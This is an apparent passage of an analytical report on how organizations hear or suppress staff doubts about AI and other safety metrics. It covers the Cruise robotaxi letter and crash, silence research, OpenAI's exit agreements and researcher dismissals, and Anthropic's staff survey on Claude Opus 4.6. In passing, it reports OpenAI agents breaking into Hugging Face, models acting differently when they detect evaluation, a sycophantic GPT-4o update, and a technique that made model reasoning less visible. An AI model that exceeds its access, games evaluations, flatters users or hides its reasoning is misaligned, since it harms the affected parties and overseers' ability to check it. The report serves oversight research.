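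### The Cruise letter and the crash

On May 19, 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to work for Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors. Two weeks later, the commission approved *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), which allowed Cruise to carry passengers on some San Francisco streets at night with no safety driver.

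The writer's most specific complaint was that cars regularly stalled in traffic, alone or in clusters, and might block emergency vehicles. Remote staff could not always move them, so some stayed in the road until a tow truck came, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. Automotive News' *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whistleblower* (2022) gives the fullest account of the letter. The writer said that one documented safety concern had gone unaddressed for six months, and that Cruise hid information about crashes from employees who worked on critical safety systems. The writer also said that colleagues "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public" but were afraid to admit it.

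A Cruise spokesperson responded that several government agencies tracked and published the company's safety record, and "it speaks for itself". Cruise also pointed to an internal survey of more than 2,000 employees that April, in which 94% of respondents agreed that "Safety is a top priority here". But an employee could agree with that statement and still think the cars weren't ready. The public record also lacked detail on the problem the writer had raised. In a document from its rulemaking on driverless vehicles, the California Public Utilities Commission explained that companies had to count collisions, citations and stops to pick up or drop off passengers more than 18 inches from the curb. They did not have to submit detailed information about cars that stopped when they should have been moving.

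Nobody outside the company confirmed who wrote the letter. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Wall Street Journal saw a copy but could not verify that the author worked at Cruise, although the author had offered to help prove it. The commission said it was looking into the concerns but did not say whether the commissioners had known about the letter when they voted. It had the power to delay the permit or attach conditions. Soon afterward, on June 28, several Cruise cars blocked an intersection until employees removed them, which supported the complaint about stalling.

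The crash that ended the service happened 16 months after the letter. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, traveling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour, according to the order from the state's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2023) that suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on October 24. The department suspended the deployment permit the same day. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists among its reasons that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had not told officials about the dragging when it met with them the day after the crash.

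The writer had complained about cars that stalled, but the failure was technically almost the opposite, because this car moved when it should have stayed still. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software mistook the impact for a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over. Cruise traced the faulty subsystem back to October 2021, so it was already in the cars when the letter arrived, but nothing the press reported from the letter concerned it. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was below even one in 10 million miles. Employees could not have learned of such a rare fault by watching cars stall at intersections.

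Cruise's handling of information is a closer parallel. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the episode, and the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors. In findings that Cruise published, the firm reported that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. In those meetings, staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead officials in the meetings.

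Cruise later faced a criminal case over its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The report left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024). Cruise accepted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement and paid a $500,000 fine. The state commission that had received the anonymous letter also found that Cruise had failed to give it a full account of the crash for 15 days. The commission settled for $112,500 and did not carry out the independent investigation that San Francisco's transport agency had asked for, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

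The letter was right about stalling, and the crash neither confirmed nor refuted its claim about readiness in general. Its author alleged that Cruise kept crash information from its own safety staff, while the later scandal was about keeping it from regulators. Both could have had the same cause, but the later findings do not prove the earlier allegation. Other internal doubts were more directly about pedestrian safety but did not match what went wrong in the crash. Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) relays a report by The Intercept that Cruise's own safety documents contained doubts about how well its cars detected children and whether they drove more carefully near them. In the October 2 crash, the car accurately detected and tracked an adult before the collision and went wrong afterwards.

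### Hindsight and missing cases

In all four cases, people drew a broader conclusion than the reassuring evidence supported. OpenAI had measured whether users liked the model, NASA's managers relied on past successes, Facebook counted only what it removed, and California's records left out stalled cars. In each case, someone close to the system also knew something that the evidence didn't reflect. Four failures cannot establish that organizations should trust insiders' doubts over their metrics.

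Hindsight is one problem, because people who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. This helps vague doubts most, since almost any later trouble seems to confirm them. If GPT-4o had become rude instead of sycophantic, the testers' feeling that it was slightly off would have looked just as prophetic. The claim that Cruise wasn't ready would have fitted any serious crash. By contrast, Facebook's staff had estimated a quantity that others could check at the time, and Ullian had counted failed rockets, so their doubts were persuasive even without a disaster. An investigator can guard against hindsight by asking which outcomes would have shown that the doubt, as originally worded, was wrong.

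Selection bias is a more serious problem. These cases are well known because something failed or leaked. Nobody writes an inquiry report about an evaluator who distrusted a metric that turned out to be sound. Suppose five of 100 product releases fail, and staff had voiced doubts before four of those five. The table shows two possibilities for the other 95.

| | Staff had doubts | Staff had no doubts | Total |
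|---|---|---|---|
| Releases that failed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound releases, if staff doubt 40% of them | 38 | 57 | 95 |
| Sound releases, if staff doubt 80% of them | 76 | 19 | 95 |

Suppose 5 of 100 releases fail, and staff doubted 4 of those 5 beforehand. If staff also doubted 40% of the sound releases, doubts are a useful warning, because 4 of the 42 doubted releases fail (9.5%), compared with 1 of the other 58 (1.7%). If they doubted 80% of the sound releases, doubts are useless as a warning, because the failure rate is 5% with or without them. Someone who studies only the failures can't distinguish these cases, because doubts came before 80% of the failures in both.

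Acting on doubts, even useful ones, can delay many sound products. In the first version, holding back every doubted release would prevent four failures and delay 38 sound products. That would be well worth it for a shuttle launch. It might not be for a chatbot update that the company can reverse in a day, and a sensible response there would be to spend a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but has not said how often expert testers had reservations about an update that then caused no trouble. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge how many good updates the new policy will delay.

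Studying failures can also make doubts look less useful than they are, because when a doubt leads to a repair, there is no failure to study. For example, a separate group tested the shuttle's software adversarially, as if they were customers. They treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and had found only about six. Feynman thought this system of checking was of the highest quality and saw none of the gradual self-deception he had found in the work on boosters and engines. If those errors had reached a flight, they might have become well-known failures.

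Feynman examined the software and the engines to find out whether the weaknesses behind the accident were confined to the boosters. Because these parts had not failed, examining them partly corrected for selection bias. He found similar weaknesses in the engines but not in the software.

Doubts that nobody voiced are missing from case studies too. OpenAI's testers spoke to colleagues, Facebook's researchers wrote notes, and the Cruise letter went to a regulator. An engineer who kept quiet would have left no record for an inquiry to find, so we can probably learn more from cases like these about organizations that overrule dissent than about staff who never express it.

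### How far the cases carry over to AI models

The GPT-4o case is directly about the evaluation of an AI model, though not about a published score. The other cases are imperfect analogies, partly because AI failures can go unnoticed. Everyone knows when a shuttle is lost, but a company may never find out that its chatbot helped someone commit fraud or gave advice that slowly made a person's illness worse. An AI safety metric can therefore be wrong for years without a known failure to study.

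Ullian could also draw on nearly 2,900 flights of broadly similar rockets, while companies replace AI models within months. A good record for one version is limited evidence about the next, especially after training changes like those in the April update. Models can also behave differently when they detect an evaluation, whereas an O-ring behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it.

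Other differences favor AI companies. A company can run a thousand new prompts overnight to measure a failure rate, whereas NASA could not fly a thousand shuttles to do the same. A company could also use Facebook's method for estimating prevalence, labeling a random sample of what people see, on chatbot conversations, subject to users' privacy. The method would work poorly for very rare harms but well for something as common as flattery. A company can also withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI did, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded.

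### What a fair sample would need

A fair test of whether doubts predict failure would start with a complete list of releases or published metrics, drawn up before anyone knew which had failed. Investigators would collect the doubts that staff expressed before each outcome, with the date, the reasons and the figure in question, and would note which releases staff had no doubts about. They would define failure in advance and follow every release for the same length of time. Whoever judged how serious and specific a doubt was should not know how the release turned out. The investigators would also have to record whether the organization acted on each doubt, so that a doubt that led to a successful repair was not counted as a false alarm.

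The sample would need to be fairly large, because failures are uncommon. In the invented example where staff doubt 80% of failing releases and 40% of sound ones, an investigator would need about 12 failures to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference was not luck. At a failure rate of 5%, that means about 240 releases. No single model has had that many major updates, but a company that counted smaller changes, or several companies that pooled their records, might reach 240 in a few years. They would have to start writing down testers' reservations at every launch, including those that nobody expects to matter.

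## Finding out why doubts stay private

An engineer who knows about a flaw in a published score may keep quiet because she fears the consequences, expects managers to ignore her, or thinks the flaw is too small to mention. Her silence looks the same to outsiders in each case. An investigator needs to know the reason, because a promise of anonymity helps a frightened employee but does little for one who expects to be ignored. Most research on why people keep quiet at work comes from other industries, and the most relevant study of technology companies covered ethics work in general, not safety metrics.

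### Fear and futility

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, argues that silence often starts with managers who dislike bad news and regard disagreement as unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to report problems. Employees come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both, and newcomers learn this belief from colleagues without testing it. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom remembered feeling unable to raise a concern with a boss at least once. The most common reason was fear of making a bad impression, for instance as a troublemaker.

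Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found both fear and a sense of futility in the technology industry. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of teams that try to get product developers to deal with harms such as racial bias. One, given the pseudonym Sam, said that arguing loudly for slowing a product down was "a risky thing to do." Another, Dave, left a company where he had started the ethics work. He expected to have to be the whistleblower if a problem surfaced around a launch, and he saw no protections for himself.

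Other participants were more discouraged than afraid. A former engineer said that no vice president wanted to defend a team that was getting in the way of a product launch. James, an intern at a company whose business depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that a harm would cost the company more than preventing it would. He never saw proof that strong. His team also had three bosses in three months. A manager who hears about a doubt may be reassigned before acting on it, and the employee may not bother to explain it again to the next manager.

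Employees who keep quiet out of fear often tell a story about a person, such as a colleague who objected and then missed a promotion. Those who think objecting is futile are more likely to describe a report that changed nothing. A new anonymous channel should bring in more reports if fear was the obstacle, but discouraged staff may ignore it until they see a report change something. OpenAI said it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). To judge whether staff trusted it, an investigator would need to know how many people used it and what happened to their reports.

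When staff don't raise problems, managers can wrongly assume there are none. A director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Agreeing in public, doubting in private

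Some people hide their doubts by saying they agree. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argued that people misstate their views when the expected damage to their reputation outweighs the satisfaction of saying what they believe. An evaluator might approve a system card in a meeting, then tell a friend that she wouldn't rely on its main result. Since her answer should change with her audience, an investigator can compare what people say under their own names with what they say when nobody can trace the answer. In the Cruise survey, where 94% agreed that safety was a top priority, it would help to know whether staff thought managers could identify them.

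People also choose words that their colleagues are more likely to listen to. Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Someone who searched her messages for ethical objections might find hardly any, even though she wasn't hiding her beliefs. An investigator who searches a company's records for the word "safety" could miss concerns for the same reason.

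When many people misstate their views, each can misjudge what the others think. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a term that goes back to work by Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz around 1930. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. Similarly, 14 members of a team of 20 might doubt a safety score while each assumes that only three or four colleagues do.

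An investigator can detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and how many colleagues they think share it. Guesses well below the true number indicate pluralistic ignorance. Doubters can also make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone agrees with them. The anonymous Cruise letter claimed that colleagues generally thought the company wasn't ready to launch. The writer may have been right or may have made this mistake, and no published count shows which.

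### How one person can silence ten

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behavior can depend on tiny differences between its members. His example was a riot, but the model works equally well for dissent. Suppose ten evaluators all doubt a score. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak up before that person will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9.

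The person with a threshold of 0 speaks unprompted. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to speak, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the first person's threshold were 1 instead of 0, perhaps because she has a mortgage application pending, nobody would be willing to go first and all ten would stay silent. They would all still doubt the score, and the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

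| Change to the group | Average threshold | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 10 of 10 |
| First person's threshold rises from 0 to 1 | 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Fourth person's threshold rises from 3 to 4 | 4.6 | 3 of 10 |
| First person leaves the company | 5.0 | 0 of 9 |

The number of people who voice doubts is therefore an unreliable measure of how many have them. A burst of dissent also doesn't prove that opinion has suddenly changed. Kuran used a similar model to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

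In the model, an outsider's question can also have a large effect. If an investigator persuades one of the two people who now have a threshold of 1 to speak, and colleagues hear about it, the other nine will follow. In a real company, people may hear only their own team, and their thresholds may change after a dismissal or a friendly reply from a manager.

### Metrics that nobody is responsible for believing

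In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while daily work goes on much as before. They called this gap between structure and practice decoupling. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

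Later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, which Ali and colleagues draw on, distinguishes two kinds of gap. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization doesn't do what its policy promises. For example, a company promises to test every release but skips some. In means-ends decoupling, the organization follows its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. A company might run the same refusal test on every model even though the score has little to do with how often users get harmful help. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to be more common where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety.

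Decoupling can keep doubts private even when nobody threatens the doubters. If a metric exists mainly to satisfy outsiders, correcting it may be nobody's job. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study found most product teams "agreeable", but the teams often didn't act because they were under pressure to launch. Engineers who were offered tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often there was no clear answer. A team given an arbitrary target can meet it without anyone asking what the number means.

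An investigator can check whether the company has test records for every release the policy covered. If the records are complete, the investigator can look for bad results and see whether any of them delayed a launch, changed a model or altered a published claim. A test that has never changed anything may be for show, or it may never have produced a bad result. The red-teamers in China whose bosses wanted the attacks to fail had a more direct reason to suspect that their tests were for show.

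Normalization of deviance, the process that made O-ring damage seem acceptable before the Challenger accident, leaves even less for an interviewer to find. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she argued that NASA's staff had not knowingly broken the rules. They analyzed each new sign of damage, found a reason to accept it, and then treated it as normal when they judged the next one. People who have gone through this process no longer have doubts to report, so even a confidential survey could miss the problem.

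Old documents are more useful. Suppose a team decides in January to investigate whenever its automatic grader disagrees with human graders on more than 2% of replies. It finds 3%, sees no harm and raises the limit to 4%. By the fall it accepts 6%, and only a new employee finds this odd. The team might have had a good reason to relax the limit, such as a study showing that most disagreements were about harmless replies. An investigator should be more worried if the only reason was that nothing had gone wrong so far.

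### Contracts, shares and publication review

Employees who want to voice their doubts publicly may have signed agreements that forbid it. Confidentiality terms prohibit disclosing company information, while non-disparagement terms prohibit criticizing the company, even with facts that are already public. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign exit agreements containing both. The non-disparagement term had no end date, and staff could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth.

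Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision that allowed it. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the obligation was mutual. A former employee's silence before May 2024 is very weak evidence of satisfaction with OpenAI's safety work, because even if OpenAI never enforced the penalty, people had to decide whether to speak without knowing whether they would lose their equity.

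That summer, the "right to warn" letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, complained that broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. In July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Five senators then asked OpenAI how it evaluated its progress on its public safety commitments, Whistleblower Network News reported.

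Publication review can keep a doubt private even when an employee is willing to state it. Many companies check their researchers' papers before release, often for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding details that would help an attacker. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, a senior adviser who left OpenAI in October 2024, said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He and the company were still talking, since Sam Altman, its chief executive, was among the people who commented on drafts of his farewell post. Brundage didn't say that reviewers had removed a criticism of a safety metric. To find out whether that happens, an investigator can compare drafts with the published versions and ask for the reason for each cut. Public safety can justify removing instructions for an attack, but removing a sentence such as "we ran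 this test only once" mainly makes the score look more reliable.

Contracts also distort research on why people stay silent. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants would not let the researchers record them. When someone refuses, an investigator should therefore ask whether a contract is the reason and, if possible, obtain the wording, since an employee may think an agreement forbids more than it does.

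### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them and have published little evidence outsiders can check.

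The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly improved performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's security team then called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It reportedly found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with him.

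All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

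In a letter published on October 8, the three wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI and that communications about the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring and to honor its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

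OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

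Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people who don't criticize it. To test this, an investigator would need the text of the policies, the dates of the alleged violations, any written reasons for the dismissals, and records of what happened to other employees who broke the same rules. If OpenAI had also dismissed employees who committed similar violations but had never raised concerns, its account would be much stronger. Disappearing messages make it harder to establish what the researchers told Greenblatt, because the deleted text could have supported either side.

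Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked for some of this information in a letter dated October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

An earlier dispute at OpenAI followed a similar pattern. The company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 post by Zvi Mowshowitz, relays his claim that OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had sent to the board. Staff who know about both cases may well be more cautious, though two disputed cases in two and a half years do not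 establish a policy of retaliation.

The dismissals could have had a chilling effect regardless of who is right about them, because colleagues respond to what they believe happened. Even a justified dismissal can frighten people if the company doesn't explain it. In the threshold example, removing the person most willing to speak silenced everyone else, whatever the reason for removing her.

OpenAI could check for a chilling effect by counting internal safety reports. Suppose staff had filed an average of six a month, and filed two in October. If reports arrive at random, chance alone would produce two or fewer in about 6% of months. It would produce four or fewer over two months less than 1% of the time. Even then, the company would have to rule out other causes, such as a smaller workforce or a fix to a problem that had prompted many of the earlier reports.

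None of the three researchers disputes a published safety figure in the quoted statements. Their case is evidence about the possible consequences of dissent at OpenAI, but gives little indication of whether staff there distrust its metrics.

### Innocent reasons for silence

An employee may reasonably think that a flaw is too minor to mention. In the invented example of 1,980 refusals in 2,000 prompts, an engineer might find two replies that the grader had wrongly passed. Correcting them would lower the refusal rate from 99.0% to 98.9%, which would hardly change anyone's decision. The 60 wrongly passed replies in the original example would matter much more. An investigator should ask for the employee's estimate of the error and check it before accepting that the flaw was minor.

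Employees may also say nothing because they believe the right people already know. They are often correct, especially if the system card mentions the problem or a colleague has filed a report. But ten people can each assume that someone else has reported a fault when nobody has. An investigator can ask each of them who they think knows, and then ask that person whether they do.

Someone who works on one part of an evaluation may not know what other teams have done. The engineer might see the faulty grader without knowing that another team reread every passing reply by hand before the company published the score. Staying silent would then do no harm, and neither would speaking up, because a colleague could have explained the correction in a minute. Such misunderstandings are likely when safety procedures are "very siloed", as the former OpenAI employee described them. Silos can also hide a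 real fault if each team assumes that another has checked. The investigator has to trace the score from the raw results to the published page to see whether the correction took place.

Finally, managers may have listened to the doubt and overruled it. This happened to the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. It also happened to two OpenAI employees who, according to Constantin's account of the House letter, warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the launch on schedule. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Congress.

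Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule a specialist, and a specialist who is overruled has not necessarily been silenced. But if the company publishes the metric without the objection, the doubt still stays private. It matters how managers reached the decision. A reply that addresses the objection, for example by showing that a second test found no problem, is evidence of honest disagreement. A reply such as "We have to ship on Thursday" explains why the company went ahead but gives no reason to think the employee was wrong.

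### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists what an investigator might hear and look for after learning that an employee doubted a score but the system card does not mention the doubt.

| Explanation | What the employee might say in confidence | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | "Look what happened to the last person who complained." | How the company treated that person, and others who did the same thing without complaining |
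| Futility | "I reported something like this last year." | Whether the report got an answer or changed anything |
| Contract or publication review | "I wrote it down, but legal took it out." | The agreement, the drafts and the reasons for each cut |
| Thought it minor | "It would move the score by a tenth of a point." | The corrected score |
| Thought it was known | "The evaluation lead must have seen it." | Whether the evaluation lead had |
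| Lacked the full picture | "I assumed another team fixed it." | The steps between the raw results and the published figure |
| Heard and outvoted | "We discussed it and I lost." | Minutes, and whether the reply dealt with the objection |

Records deserve more weight than employees' explanations, because people don't always know or admit why they kept quiet. A frightened engineer may persuade herself that a flaw is trivial, and someone who never got around to reporting it may later say that the culture made reporting impossible. Asking employees how large they think the error is before asking why they didn't report it gives them less reason to adjust their estimate to fit their excuse.

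Several explanations can apply at once. An engineer might think a flaw is probably minor, suspect that her manager knows about it, and remember a colleague the company fired. She might have spoken up if only one of these had been true. An investigator who finds an innocent reason should still ask the engineer what she thinks would have happened if she had raised the problem.

The strongest evidence of suppression would be an instruction to leave a known fault out of a system card, or a draft showing that someone deleted a mention of the fault without correcting the score. Retaliation is harder to prove, because managers can usually cite another reason for a dismissal or a missed promotion. A single case may never be clear, but a company's records over several years could show whether employees who questioned its metrics left or missed promotions more often than colleagues with similar jobs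 and performance ratings.

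## Asking staff what they think without distorting the answer

A survey can show how many employees doubt a safety metric, but the result depends on how the organization words the questions and handles awkward answers. The best-documented example is Anthropic's survey of its own staff for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic asked about the model's abilities, not about trust in its published figures, but it then published the answers as its main evidence that the model was below a danger threshold.

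### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

A model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working. Anthropic built automated tests to show that a model fell short, but Opus 4.6 saturated most of them. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability, and the model scored 0.61. On a task about making code run faster, Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, and the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental tooling.

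Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with better tooling, the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time the company deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less are less able to judge it.

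Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it barely improved their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views and said that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

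In the system card, Anthropic published both the original answers and the outcome of the follow-up. It also conceded that the case for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model". In the risk report's summary of the survey, however, Anthropic wrote only that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Someone who read only that summary would not learn that almost a third of the participants had first answered differently.

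Anthropic might not have needed a unanimous result. It had set no pass mark in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from staff in most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 arguably falls short of that. The company could have published the original answers in the risk report and still argued that the model was below the threshold.

The five participants answered a question about a model, and the published accounts do not record what they thought of the sentence that later summarized their views. They were therefore not necessarily skeptical of Anthropic's metrics.

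### METR's objections

METR examined the survey as part of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence of this.

One of its main objections was to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 participants would have chosen this option whether they put the chance at 1% or at 40%, which is not very low. Anthropic could have reported "0 of 16" in either case.

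METR also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 randomized trial, experienced software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR was especially skeptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed what it could do with the best tooling. This objection matters less in a survey of private doubt. Anthropic needed its employees' opinions to be accurate because it used them as evidence about a model. An investigator studying doubt only has to find out what people believe, and can check afterwards whether they are right.

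METR considered the wording a smaller problem. The questionnaire was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is the stricter safety level at stake. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input in ruling that level out or in. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee who read this would know which answer the company expected and what the other answer might lead to.

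METR considered the follow-up another minor issue. Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied higher risk, and employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed these five people hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

Following up with only some respondents can distort a result even when nobody is pressured to change their answer. Suppose 40 of 100 employees think a model meets a threshold, and one in ten of both those who think so and those who don't ticks the wrong box by mistake. Then 36 of the 40 say yes, and so do 6 of the other 60, which makes 42. If the company questions only those who said yes, the 6 correct their mistake and the count falls to 36, but the 4 who ticked "no" by mistake get no chance to correct theirs. Following up with everyone would have given the correct count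 of 40.

This kind of follow-up sometimes helps. If only 10 of the 100 employees believed that the model met the threshold, 18 would say yes at first, and selective follow-up would reduce the count to 9, much closer to the truth. Anthropic may have been in this position, since it had noticed real inconsistencies. But it could have applied the same test to the other 11 participants. Estimates of the productivity gain from the model ranged from 30% to 700%, and anyone who reported a very large gain but called a replacement unlikely might also have misunderstood the question.

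METR's most concrete finding was about one of the five. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and had never directly answered the question about the threshold. METR wrote in a summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", which described the tooling improvements in the questionnaire but was missing from the risk report.

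METR also counted the small sample as a weakness. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, the five original positive answers would be compatible with between about 11% and 59% of staff holding that view. Even if none of the 16 had actually held it, the result would be compatible with a true share as high as 17%.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view soon after the release, writing in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions was "breaking down". A badly designed survey can accompany a correct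 finding, so an employee could have doubted the survey while agreeing about the risk.

### What Anthropic changed in later surveys

For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tooling. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had with Opus 4.6, but this time it published the answers without holding any. The share of positive answers was 28%, close to the original 31% for Opus 4.6.

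Anthropic also gave the survey a smaller role. It decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made this judgment after talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for the decision, and gave examples of the model's mistakes to illustrate it. The survey became more transparent, but the finding came to depend more on one official's interpretation of informal conversations that nobody outside the company can count.

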